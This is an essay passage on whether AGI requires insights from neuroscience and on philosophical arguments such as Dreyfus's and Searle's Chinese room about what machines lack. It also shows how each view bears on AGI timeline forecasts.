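In 1943 the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a mathematical model of a neuron, or nerve cell, that is either on or off. It turns on when enough of the neurons feeding into it are on. A neuron that needs both of its inputs on represents "and", while one that needs only one represents "or", so a network of them can work out whether a complicated logical statement is true. The two were trying to describe the nervous system and laid the foundation for AI by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

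Their paper also influenced the design of computers. Zador recounts in The Transmitter, an online neuroscience magazine, that John von Neumann's 1945 plan for the EDVAC computer had a chapter on whether the machine was brain-like enough. Von Neumann cited only the paper by McCulloch and Pitts. But people would almost certainly have built computers without the paper, since Claude Shannon had shown in 1937 that electrical switches could carry out the same logic.

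The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added a practical way to learn. His perceptron, published in 1958, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. After a wrong answer, it changes the weights of the active inputs to make the same mistake less likely. Two years later the electrical engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a similar device, which they named after the neuron. They derived its learning rule by minimising the squared error, a standard technique in engineering, so someone would probably have found the rule without knowing about the brain. It is less clear that anyone would have thought to build a machine from many simple connected units without knowing that brains are built that way.

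### Convolutional networks

The case that AI has needed neuroscience is strongest in computer vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex, which they called simple cells, respond to a particular pattern of light in a particular place, such as a bar at a certain angle. They later described complex cells, which respond to the same bar anywhere within a small area, and suggested that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells.

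The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his neocognitron of 1980. One layer of the network detects the same small features all over the image, the next combines the results from neighbouring places, and later layers repeat these two steps. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type to read handwritten postcodes. AlexNet, the 2012 program that Hernandez and Brown used to measure algorithmic progress, is also a network of this type, called a *convolutional network*.

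In this case a discovery about the brain led to the design, but engineers could have reached it another way. An object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, so it makes sense to use one feature detector everywhere instead of learning a separate one for each position. Image-processing programs already applied fixed filters in this way.

A later result also suggests that the design is dispensable. In 2020, researchers at Google cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which has no convolutional layers. It did worse than good convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Copying the visual cortex had reduced the amount of training data needed, but was unnecessary for developers who had enough data.

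### Backpropagation

*Backpropagation* is the standard way to train a neural network. The program measures the error in the network's answer, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Backpropagation did not come from studying neurons. Engineers worked out similar calculations around 1960 to find the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets, and in 1970 the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published a general version for computer programs. The method became popular in 1986, when the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed that a network could use it to learn useful internal features.

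Brains may not be able to use backpropagation. A neuron sends spikes down its output fibre in one direction, and nobody has found a return path that carries precise error signals to every synapse. Gaurav Suri and James McClelland, who study the mind with neural networks, think the brain can't use this method, according to Science and Culture's *What Makes a Mind?* (2026). Other neuroscientists are looking for ways the brain might approximate it.

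Psychologists still had a large influence on this part of the history. Most AI researchers of the 1970s wrote programs that followed explicit rules. Rumelhart, McClelland and others kept working on neural networks partly because they wanted models of human thought. Without them, engineers might have waited years to try the method on large networks.

### Learning from reward and from old experience

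*Temporal-difference learning* does come from the study of animals, though not of their brains. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns from a reward only to the extent that the reward surprises it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to predictions that change from moment to moment. In their method, a program estimates the value of each situation and corrects the estimate using:

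error = reward + discount x value of the new situation - value of the old situation

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning a board game at 50 percent, makes a move and then estimates it at 70 percent. With no reward yet and a discount of 1, the error is 0.2. The program therefore raises its estimate for the earlier position a little, without waiting for the game to end.

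Neuroscientists found the match with the brain afterwards. In experiments led by Wolfram Schultz, monkeys received drops of juice while electrodes recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired when the light came on instead, and if the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the error in the formula behaves the same way.

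The engineer Arthur Samuel had also come close to the method in 1959, when he described a draughts program that adjusted its score for a position to agree with the score it gave to positions a few moves later. He didn't mention animal learning. Sutton and Barto's version was more general and had a better theory, so psychology probably helped people develop the method some years sooner. But someone extending Samuel's work might well have arrived at it too.

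*Experience replay* has a similar history. A program stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them, so that it learns more from each one. Long-Ji Lin introduced the method in 1992 because trial and error was slow and expensive. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that when cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, were active together while the rat explored, they tended to be active together again during sleep. When DeepMind used replay to train a program on Atari video games, its researchers called it biologically inspired. The finding in rats may well have encouraged them, but Lin already had a sufficient engineering reason to use replay before that finding was published.

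### Transformers and reasoning

Google researchers introduced the *transformer* in 2017. Earlier language networks processed one word at a time, which left much of a modern chip idle. A transformer can process all the words in its training text at once. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other available word is and takes an average weighted by relevance. In "Maria put the kettle on because she wanted tea", the network can give "Maria" a high weight when it processes "she".

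The designers called this operation attention. Grace Huckins reports in *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, an account of a 2024 symposium at Stanford University, that transformers don't obviously resemble brain networks but descend from research on attention in psychology. The connection is loose, because psychologists usually study attention as a way of coping with limited capacity, whereas a transformer compares every part of its input with every other part, which takes a lot of computation. Its designers wanted to make translation programs better and faster to train, and would have had reason to do so even if nobody had studied human attention.

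The latest advance is training language models to reason with reinforcement learning. The model writes out many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek described a version of this in January 2025. One of its models improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and learnt to write longer chains of reasoning without being shown examples. Reinforcement learning comes partly from research on animals, but the new ingredients, a capable language model and answers that a computer could check, did not require a discovery about the brain.

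### Which way the ideas went

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. For example, the theory of temporal-difference learning existed before anyone used it to explain dopamine. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo gives another example in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024). Decades of anatomy had produced maps of the monkey's visual areas but hadn't explained how those areas process an image. Around 2013 his group used AI methods to tune networks for recognising objects, and those networks led to what he considers the best current models of that part of the brain.

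In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Keith Murray generalises from such cases to argue that engineers usually solve the hard problem first and neuroscientists then use the solution to build their theories. His claim fits the history since about 1980 better than it fits the earlier work of McCulloch and Pitts or of Hubel and Wiesel.

The neuroscientist Renato Duarte used citations to study the connection between AI and neuroscience. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), he writes that the way recent AI achievements work owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience. He finds that the connection between the fields is real and growing, but that neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts.

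Two replies summarised on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page say that Duarte's measure misses a good deal. One points out that people carried ideas between the fields without leaving a citation, which is persuasive because many of the early researchers were psychologists. The other notes that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. These parallels are less persuasive, because engineers may have found the same solutions independently.

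### The case for studying the brain

Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind. In *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis and colleagues (2017) argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work. The human brain is the only proof that any does, so it is a sensible place to look. They expect neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and to support existing ones, because a method that is also found in the brain is more likely to belong in a complete intelligent system. Neuroscience could still support existing algorithms even if Gershman is right about the direction in which ideas flow. For example, knowing that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors gave AI researchers a reason to persist with reinforcement learning when its results were still modest.

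Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, call for investment in NeuroAI, research that joins neuroscience and AI. The 27 authors include LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to handle the physical world as well as the real animal does. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. Such abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and language over a comparatively short time, so the authors suspect that the difficult part of intelligence is what people share with other animals.

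If they are right, success at language and mathematics makes AI look closer to AGI than it is. But a machine can do much cognitive work without a beaver's skills, so the argument is stronger for definitions of AGI that include manual jobs.

Jeff Hawkins, another of the 27 authors and the founder of the research company Numenta, has a more specific theory, in which the neocortex contains about 150,000 small columns that all work in much the same way. Each column learns models of objects by tracking where on an object each sensation occurs, and the columns combine their results to identify the object. He thinks truly intelligent machines will have to work on the same principles. But language models have done many things that he would not have expected from a system without such columns, so machines may not need to work this way even if the theory describes how people think.

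Adam Marblestone, who also co-wrote the NeuroAI paper, suggests that the key to how the brain learns is its objectives, and thinks AI researchers have looked for it in the wrong place. He makes this case in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. A language model has one simple learning objective, which is to predict the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many objectives, which differ by brain area and stage of development and together form a curriculum. This could explain how children learn so much from so little without a large store of inborn facts.

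It is unclear how genes can specify such objectives. Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed because LeCun is listening and hears him describe LeCun's theory badly. Podcasts did not exist when the human brain evolved, yet some inborn mechanism has to connect a general concern about offending important people to concepts the brain learnt later. Drawing on the work of Steven Byrnes, Marblestone proposes that one part of the brain learns to predict when the older, inborn part is about to react. If it has learnt to predict fear at the sight of a spider, it can also predict fear when someone mentions a spider on your back.

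Marblestone calls the importance of these objectives a hunch and doesn't claim to know how the brain does it. He also suggests that each area of the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model is built to predict only what comes next. Since at least 2018, engineers have built systems that fill in missing words using the text on both sides, but next-word prediction has been the more successful basis for general systems. That doesn't refute his idea about objectives, which developers have tested much less.

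Efficiency is a more practical reason to study brains. At the Stanford symposium, the computer scientist James Landay suggested that the brain, which runs on 20 watts, could inspire more efficient algorithms. Huckins reports that Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, said in a podcast that AI could learn from how people seek out new information, for example by asking questions. Using data more efficiently could affect when AGI arrives, but energy efficiency probably matters less, because a machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs about $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

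### The case for doing without it

Sutton, who helped bring research on animal learning into AI, wrote the best-known argument against building human ideas into machines. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried to build in what people know about the problem. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, later worked better. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made.

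The neuroscientist Ankit Patel referred to the essay at the National Academies workshop in March 2024. He said that building powerful AI no longer requires insights from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. He wanted reviewers to be sceptical of grant proposals that promise to advance AI. But he thought that understanding the biases that evolution has given human learning would help AI.

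Sutton's essay doesn't really settle the argument about the brain. Its main examples are about knowledge of a subject, such as which chess positions are good. A general learning algorithm copied from the brain would be the kind of method Sutton favours, as his work on temporal-difference learning shows. The essay does count against copying the contents of an adult mind, or the many special-purpose mechanisms an animal is born with.

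Patel's claim about data and processing power is also too strong, because Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. But neuroscience doesn't appear to have supplied those algorithms. Developers have gone from GPT-3 to systems that prove open conjectures while still using transformers and backpropagation. This progress is the best evidence that they don't need to understand the brain for most of the abilities they have tried to produce.

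Dan Yamins at Stanford, who worked on DiCarlo's models of vision, similarly thinks that neuroscience clearly influenced neural networks but that artificial systems can now develop independently. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that computers can easily perform mathematical operations that biological networks can't, so the best design for a chip may differ from the best design for living tissue. It also contrasts the rapid pace of computing with the slow progress of neuroscience. If both neuroscience and engineering could lead to AGI, that difference favours engineering.

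### What aviators learnt from birds

People who think AI doesn't need neuroscience often point out that aircraft don't flap their wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say in their standard AI textbook that flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* replies that the Wrights were deeply interested in how birds fly and read books on ornithology. It also quotes the NeuroAI paper's objection that aircraft designers never aimed for "bird-level" flight, while many AI researchers do aim for human-level intelligence. This is a fair limit on the analogy, because an aircraft that can't land on a branch can still be useful, but a machine that can't do some ordinary cognitive tasks isn't an AGI. Still, an AGI doesn't have to produce human abilities the way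 the brain does.

Both sides can find some support in the history of flight. Otto Lilienthal studied storks, published a book in 1889 on bird flight as the basis of aviation, and made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights used his measurements of curved wings. They also needed a way to keep an aircraft level, and Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers controlled their gliders by twisting the wings similarly.

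Much of what the Wrights needed had no counterpart in birds. A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward, but in 1799 George Cayley had separated an aircraft's wing from the device that propels it. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced too little lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested small model wings in it. They also had to design propellers and a light petrol engine.

Orville Wright later denied that he and Wilbur had learnt even the principle of control from birds. In a 1941 letter he said he couldn't think of anything they had first learnt by watching birds, and that they had worked out a principle and then looked to see whether birds used it. He compared it to learning a trick from a magician, because you notice how it works only once you know what to look for. He was writing four decades later, so his memory may be less reliable than Wilbur's letter. But the brothers' accounts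 show how hard it is to establish where an idea came from, even when the inventors describe it.

Inventors learned from birds that heavy objects could fly and which problems to work on, but to build aircraft they didn't need to know how a bird's muscles or nerves worked. Similarly, AI researchers might learn a lot from studying what people can do and how they learn, but very little from studying individual neurons.

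### Understanding the learner but not the adult

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, takes a position between the two camps. In his series on brain-like AGI, which begins with *What's the problem & Why work on it now*, he argues that about 96 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts life with nothing useful in it and learns from experience. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies inborn reactions and the reward signals that guide the learning.

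On this view, engineers need the brain's learning algorithm but don't need to understand what an adult brain has learnt. They would also need some kind of reward signals, though not all of the human ones. Developers of language models similarly write a fairly short training program and can't explain most of the billions of numbers it produces. Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a tiny worm. The worm's neurons carry out many special behaviours that evolution tuned one by one, while a general learning algorithm has to work for subjects that played no part in its evolution.

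This is a useful reply to people who infer from the brain's complexity that AGI must be far away. Its weakest point is the claim that the cortex learns almost everything. Zador thinks the genome gives animals highly structured brains, and studies of infants suggest that they understand something about objects very early. If much of the necessary structure is in the cortex at birth, engineers would have to discover that structure or find a substitute for it in training.

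Byrnes also doubts that language models will lead to AGI. But his account of the brain doesn't imply that a machine must use the same algorithm.

### Why the cases can't settle it

We can't test how AI would have developed without neuroscience. The closest evidence comes from ideas that researchers reached independently of it, as when Samuel came close to temporal-difference learning by thinking about draughts. But Samuel, Widrow and the others worked when people already compared computers to brains, so even these cases aren't fully independent.

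The cases are also selected from successes, which are mostly what history books record. A fair test would include both brain-inspired and purely mathematical projects that failed, and compare the success rates of the two approaches. In *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired about what neuroscience can offer AI, one speaker compares principles from the study of brains to seeds that may or may not grow when engineers scale them up.

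Even if these cases were a fair sample, they could prove little. Someone who began with no opinion about how often advances need brain science can estimate the chance that the next one will by using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of cases that did and two to the total. If the model neuron and perceptron count as one advance, and none of the resulting seven needed brain science, the chance is (0 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 11 percent. If AGI requires three more advances, the chance that at least one needs brain science is 1 - (8/9 x 9/10 x 10/11), or 27 percent. If the model neuron did need brain science, these figures become 22 and 49 percent.

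Past cases may also be a poor guide to future ones. Engineers first solved the problems that suited their methods, so understanding the brain may help more with the problems that remain. For a forecast, it also matters how much sooner an idea came from neuroscience than it would have come from engineers alone. If engineers would have found it two years later, the neuroscience wasn't necessary, but it still changed the date by two years.

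### What researchers think is missing

In the autumn of 2025, three prominent AI researchers told Dwarkesh Patel in separate interviews that current models lacked something important. Sutton said language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He thought understanding a squirrel would get someone most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models couldn't keep learning from experience and that it would take about a decade to make AI agents that work like good employees. But he warned against comparing models closely with animals, because evolution produced animals, while training on human text produces something quite different, which he likened to a ghost.

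Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, said that models generalise much worse than people do. He expected a system that learns like a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, and thought that building one would take new ideas as well as more computing power. He suspected that emotions help people to judge how well they are doing long before they get a result, and mentioned a man who could hardly make decisions after brain damage removed his emotions. This suggestion about emotions is close to Marblestone's idea about reward signals. Sutskever said that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires.

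None of the three said that researchers must understand the brain first. A missing ability supports that view only if engineers can't produce the ability by other means. Within a year of these interviews, GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed. This doesn't answer Sutton's or Karpathy's objection about lasting learning, but it suggests that engineers can narrow a gap in generalisation faster than the interviews implied.

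Advocates of NeuroAI still doubt that engineering will be enough. According to a hostile summary by the blogger dyb in *Harnad Won*, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a follow-up paper from April 2026, lists physical incompetence and brittleness among the fundamental gaps in current AI and sets out a 20-year roadmap.

The computational neuroscientist David Sussillo has worked in both neuroscience and AI, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and a post at Stanford. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him, describes the two fields as having grown apart. It presents AI as something that may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still provide useful ideas for AI in the long term. If AGI arrives within a few years, those ideas will come too late to affect the date. If AI progress stalls, AI tools may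 help neuroscientists find them sooner than they would at neuroscience's past pace.

### What each view implies for dates

| View | Effect on a forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers must understand the brain | AGI waits for discoveries in neuroscience, which on a 20-year roadmap could mean the 2040s | Engineers close the remaining gaps with methods that owe nothing new to the brain |
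| Brain science would speed things up greatly (Hassabis and colleagues, Zador and colleagues, Marblestone) | AGI comes sooner if neuroscience gets more money and better tools, but may come without them | Brain-inspired methods keep failing to beat ordinary ones given equal data and computing power |
| Engineers need only the learning algorithm (Byrnes) | The date is very uncertain, and progress could be sudden once someone finds the algorithm | Language models become AGI, or the cortex turns out to depend on a lot of inborn structure |
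| The brain offers loose inspiration (Gershman) | Neuroscience changes the date little | A recent discovery about the brain leads directly to a large advance in AI |
| Engineers can do without the brain (Yamins, Ankit Patel) | Trends in computing power and algorithms are the best guide | Progress stalls for years despite more resources, and an idea from neuroscience restarts it |

Byrnes's view is consistent with AGI arriving early as well as late. Current training runs already use more computation than Cotra's estimate for a human childhood, so an algorithm as efficient as the brain's might need no more hardware than developers have.

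The history so far favours the last two views. Brain science gave AI the neural network and probably hastened several later ideas, but its direct contribution has shrunk as AI has advanced. Forecasters therefore have little reason to add decades to their estimates for neuroscience to catch up. Adding a shorter delay is reasonable, because lasting learning from a few experiences is still an unsolved problem in AI, and brains are the only systems known to do it well. That delay should shrink if engineers produce such learning by their own methods, and grow if several more years of effort bring no progress.

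## Philosophical arguments about what machines lack

Even if engineers can do without neuroscience, they will fail if machines lack something that no engineering can supply. Several philosophers have argued that machines do lack something of this kind. A forecaster can allow for that possibility with one multiplication:

chance of AGI by a date = chance that no barrier exists x chance of AGI by that date if no barrier exists

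Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some barrier will stop people from ever building AGI. If the forecaster would put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 70 percent without a barrier, the forecast falls to 0.9 x 0.7, or 63 percent.

The median date also moves later, but usually not by much. If a forecaster gives a barrier a 10 percent chance, the chance of AGI assuming no barrier has to reach 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56 percent, for the overall chance to reach 50 percent. If the chance assuming no barrier rises by two percentage points a year, the median moves later by less than three years. Only a forecaster who thinks a barrier is at least as likely as not has no median date.

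The formula applies only to barriers to performance. Whether a machine is an AGI depends on what it can do, so an argument that it would have no inner life, whatever it did, shouldn't by itself change an estimate of when AGI could be built.

### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared such claims to alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and described a pattern of dramatic early successes followed by unexpected difficulties. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with little to show beyond mechanical dictionaries.

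Most programs of the time stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them, an approach now called symbolic AI. Dreyfus argued that people don't deal with everyday situations this way. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the result might also depend on whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, or whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program could never finish checking every fact that might matter, and if it checked only the usual ones, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. People, he thought, keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining each one.

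He found a similar problem in language. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. A program that has to settle the meaning of every other word before it can settle any one of them will never settle any. People avoid this problem by leaving most meanings vague and making them only as precise as the situation requires.

In later work, including his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus traced these abilities to the body. An experienced driver feels when to change gear and doesn't consult a rule about engine speed. His argument has three premises:

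1. Human intelligence rests on practical know-how, which people acquire by having bodies and needs in a familiar world.
2. Nobody can write this know-how down as explicit rules.
3. A digital computer can only follow explicit rules.

If all three premises are true, no digital computer can match human intelligence, so this argument does concern performance. The second premise has held up well. Symbolic programs stayed brittle outside narrow subjects, and developers made their large advances in language and vision after they stopped writing rules and began training neural networks on examples.

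The argument fails at its third premise. A computer running a neural network follows explicit rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but none of them is a rule about horses or grammar. The network can learn from examples to make distinctions that nobody has put into words. This approach already existed in Dreyfus's day. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote an essay on the two schools of early AI, contrasting researchers who relied on logic and problem solving with others who relied on statistics and learning and tried to simulate neurons.

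Dreyfus denied that the brain follows rules about symbols, but he allowed that it might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols. In a related reply, Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that if the brain is such a system, engineers can try to build artificial systems that work in the same way. He replies similarly to the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues from Gödel's theorem.

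The 1965 paper is specific enough to check. It sorts intelligent activities into four areas according to how well digital computers could handle them:

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's view of digital computers | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Suitable | Computers do these easily |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Suitable | Computers do these easily |
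| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, proofs in mathematics with no mechanical test for truth | Suitable only to a small extent | Programs beat the best players and prove open conjectures |
| Everyday, informal activity | Translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns, riddles | Totally intractable | Neural networks on digital computers translate well and recognise objects in photographs |

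The computer scientist Seymour Papert objected early on, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (The Daily Papert), that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Papert's tone was as combative as Dreyfus's, but his criticism is sound and applies to many later claims about what machines can never do.

Dreyfus later doubted that even neural networks would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. Language models' success at translation and mathematics is evidence against his view for much cognitive work. His case is stronger for manual skills and for open-ended jobs where much of the difficulty is noticing which facts matter.

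### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued against a different claim, that a computer running the right program would literally understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant to show conclusively that digital computers can't understand language or think, now or in the future.

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) began with a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

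Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to hand back in response to those he receives. The people outside call the symbols he receives questions and the ones he returns answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

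The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument's two key claims as "brains cause minds" and "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics". Syntax is how symbols are arranged and the rules for handling them, while semantics is what they mean. If a program consists only of syntax, running it can't be enough to produce understanding.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Others proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes would produce the right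 answers, but Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese.

These answers rely on intuition, but few people have reliable intuitions about a process as long as running a language model by hand. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 x 10^11 operations to produce one token, so a man doing one operation a second would take about 11,000 years per token. This weakens the argument without refuting it, and many philosophers still accept it.

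Searle's thought experiment assumes that the program performs perfectly, so forecasters don't need to settle whether he was right. He had no objection to using computers to model and study the mind. He agreed that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person, at least until we learnt that it was following a program. He also thought that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, possibly with a different chemistry. Someone who fully accepts his argument can still expect a computer to translate contracts or run a laboratory by 2030, while denying that it understands what it is doing.

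### Do words need contact with the world?

Searle thought that putting the computer inside a robot, with cameras and limbs to connect its symbols to things, would add nothing. The man in the room would receive extra symbols from a camera and send out others that moved the robot's legs, without knowing where the first came from or what the second did.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew the opposite lesson. In 1990 he described the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to other words. He proposed connecting a basic set of words to things by learning to recognise those things through the senses. Other words could then be defined using the basic ones. For example, someone who can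 recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, but has never seen the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It gets through small talk, but when the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks in defence, the octopus has no useful advice.

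Unlike the Chinese room, this story includes a prediction about performance, and that prediction has not held up well. Language models routinely give sensible advice about physical situations that their training text doesn't describe. This is partly because their training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus heard only two people's conversation. People wrote the training text in response to the world, so its patterns carry information about the world.

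In an experiment with the board game Othello, a network formed a model of the board from symbols alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could work out from its internal activity which squares held which colour of disc. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. Othello is far simpler than the physical world, though, and a complete list of moves determines the position exactly, whereas a written description rarely determines every detail of a situation.

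Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems trained purely on text. Leading models now learn from images and sound as well, which may provide the missing contact with the world. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of robot actions. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded 62 percent of the time in situations missing from the robot data, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which had learnt mainly from robot data. Knowledge from the web evidently carried over to physical action. If intelligence depends on a body, learning to control a robot should also improve a model's abstract reasoning, but the RT-2 experiments didn't test that.

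Some supporters of *embodiment*, the view that thinking depends on having a body, would say that pictures and recordings aren't enough, because a mind has to act, see the consequences and have something at stake. People born blind or without limbs grow up with normal intelligence, so general intelligence doesn't need a complete human body. But they all have some body and some way of affecting their surroundings, so these cases can't show that a mind could exist without either.

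If general intelligence requires physical experience, AGI would be delayed but not prevented, because engineers can build robots. A forecaster then needs to average two forecasts, weighted by how likely it is that machines need this experience. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2045 is 70 percent if they don't need it and 40 percent if they do, because robots collect it slowly. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they need it, the overall chance is 0.7 x 70 + 0.3 x 40, or 61 percent.

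### Does general intelligence require consciousness?

A creature is conscious if being that creature feels like something. Consciousness is a barrier to AGI only if some cognitive tasks require it and machines can't have it. Someone who gives each of these claims a 30 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance of this barrier at 9 percent.

The best evidence that consciousness has a function comes from people with *blindsight*, who have lost conscious vision in part of their visual field because of damage to the visual cortex. When researchers press them to guess where an object is in that area, they do much better than chance. But they rarely use this information unprompted, as they would if they consciously saw the object. This may be because flexible, self-directed behaviour depends on consciousness. Alternatively, the damage may also have cut the connections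 that carry visual information to the brain areas used for planning and speech, in which case a machine would need only equivalent connections, not consciousness.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a form of *biological naturalism*, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. He links consciousness to the way a brain regulates the body that keeps it alive, and he doubts that a computer could be conscious just by running the right program. But he also argues that machines could become far more intelligent without becoming conscious. He thinks people wrongly assume that intelligence and consciousness always go together because they see the two together in humans.

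Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* separates the two even more sharply. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which a physical system's parts affect one another as a unified whole. An ordinary computer chip scores very low because of its wiring, whatever program it runs. On this theory, even a perfect simulation of a human brain on such a chip would have almost no consciousness, though it could produce the same answers as the person.

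Functionalist theories imply almost the reverse. According to the psychologist Bernard Baars's *global workspace theory*, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and compete to put information into a shared workspace. Information that gets in becomes available to all the other processes at once, including memory, planning and speech, and this makes it conscious. Such a workspace could well be useful for general intelligence, and engineers could build one because it is a way of organising information. On this theory, the resulting machine might be conscious as a by-product.

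Consciousness would be a barrier to artificial general intelligence only if intelligence required consciousness, or the same organisation, and computers couldn't have it. Seth and Tononi give reasons to doubt that computers can be conscious, but not to think that intelligence needs consciousness. The global workspace theory gives some reason to think intelligence needs the same organisation as consciousness, but under this theory machines could have that organisation. Experiments haven't yet shown which theory is right. In 2025 a large collaboration that included supporters of both integrated information theory and the global workspace theory reported tests on 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of each theory.

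### Chalmers's argument that AGI is possible

Chalmers also argues directly that people will build human-level AI. His argument uses brain emulation:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
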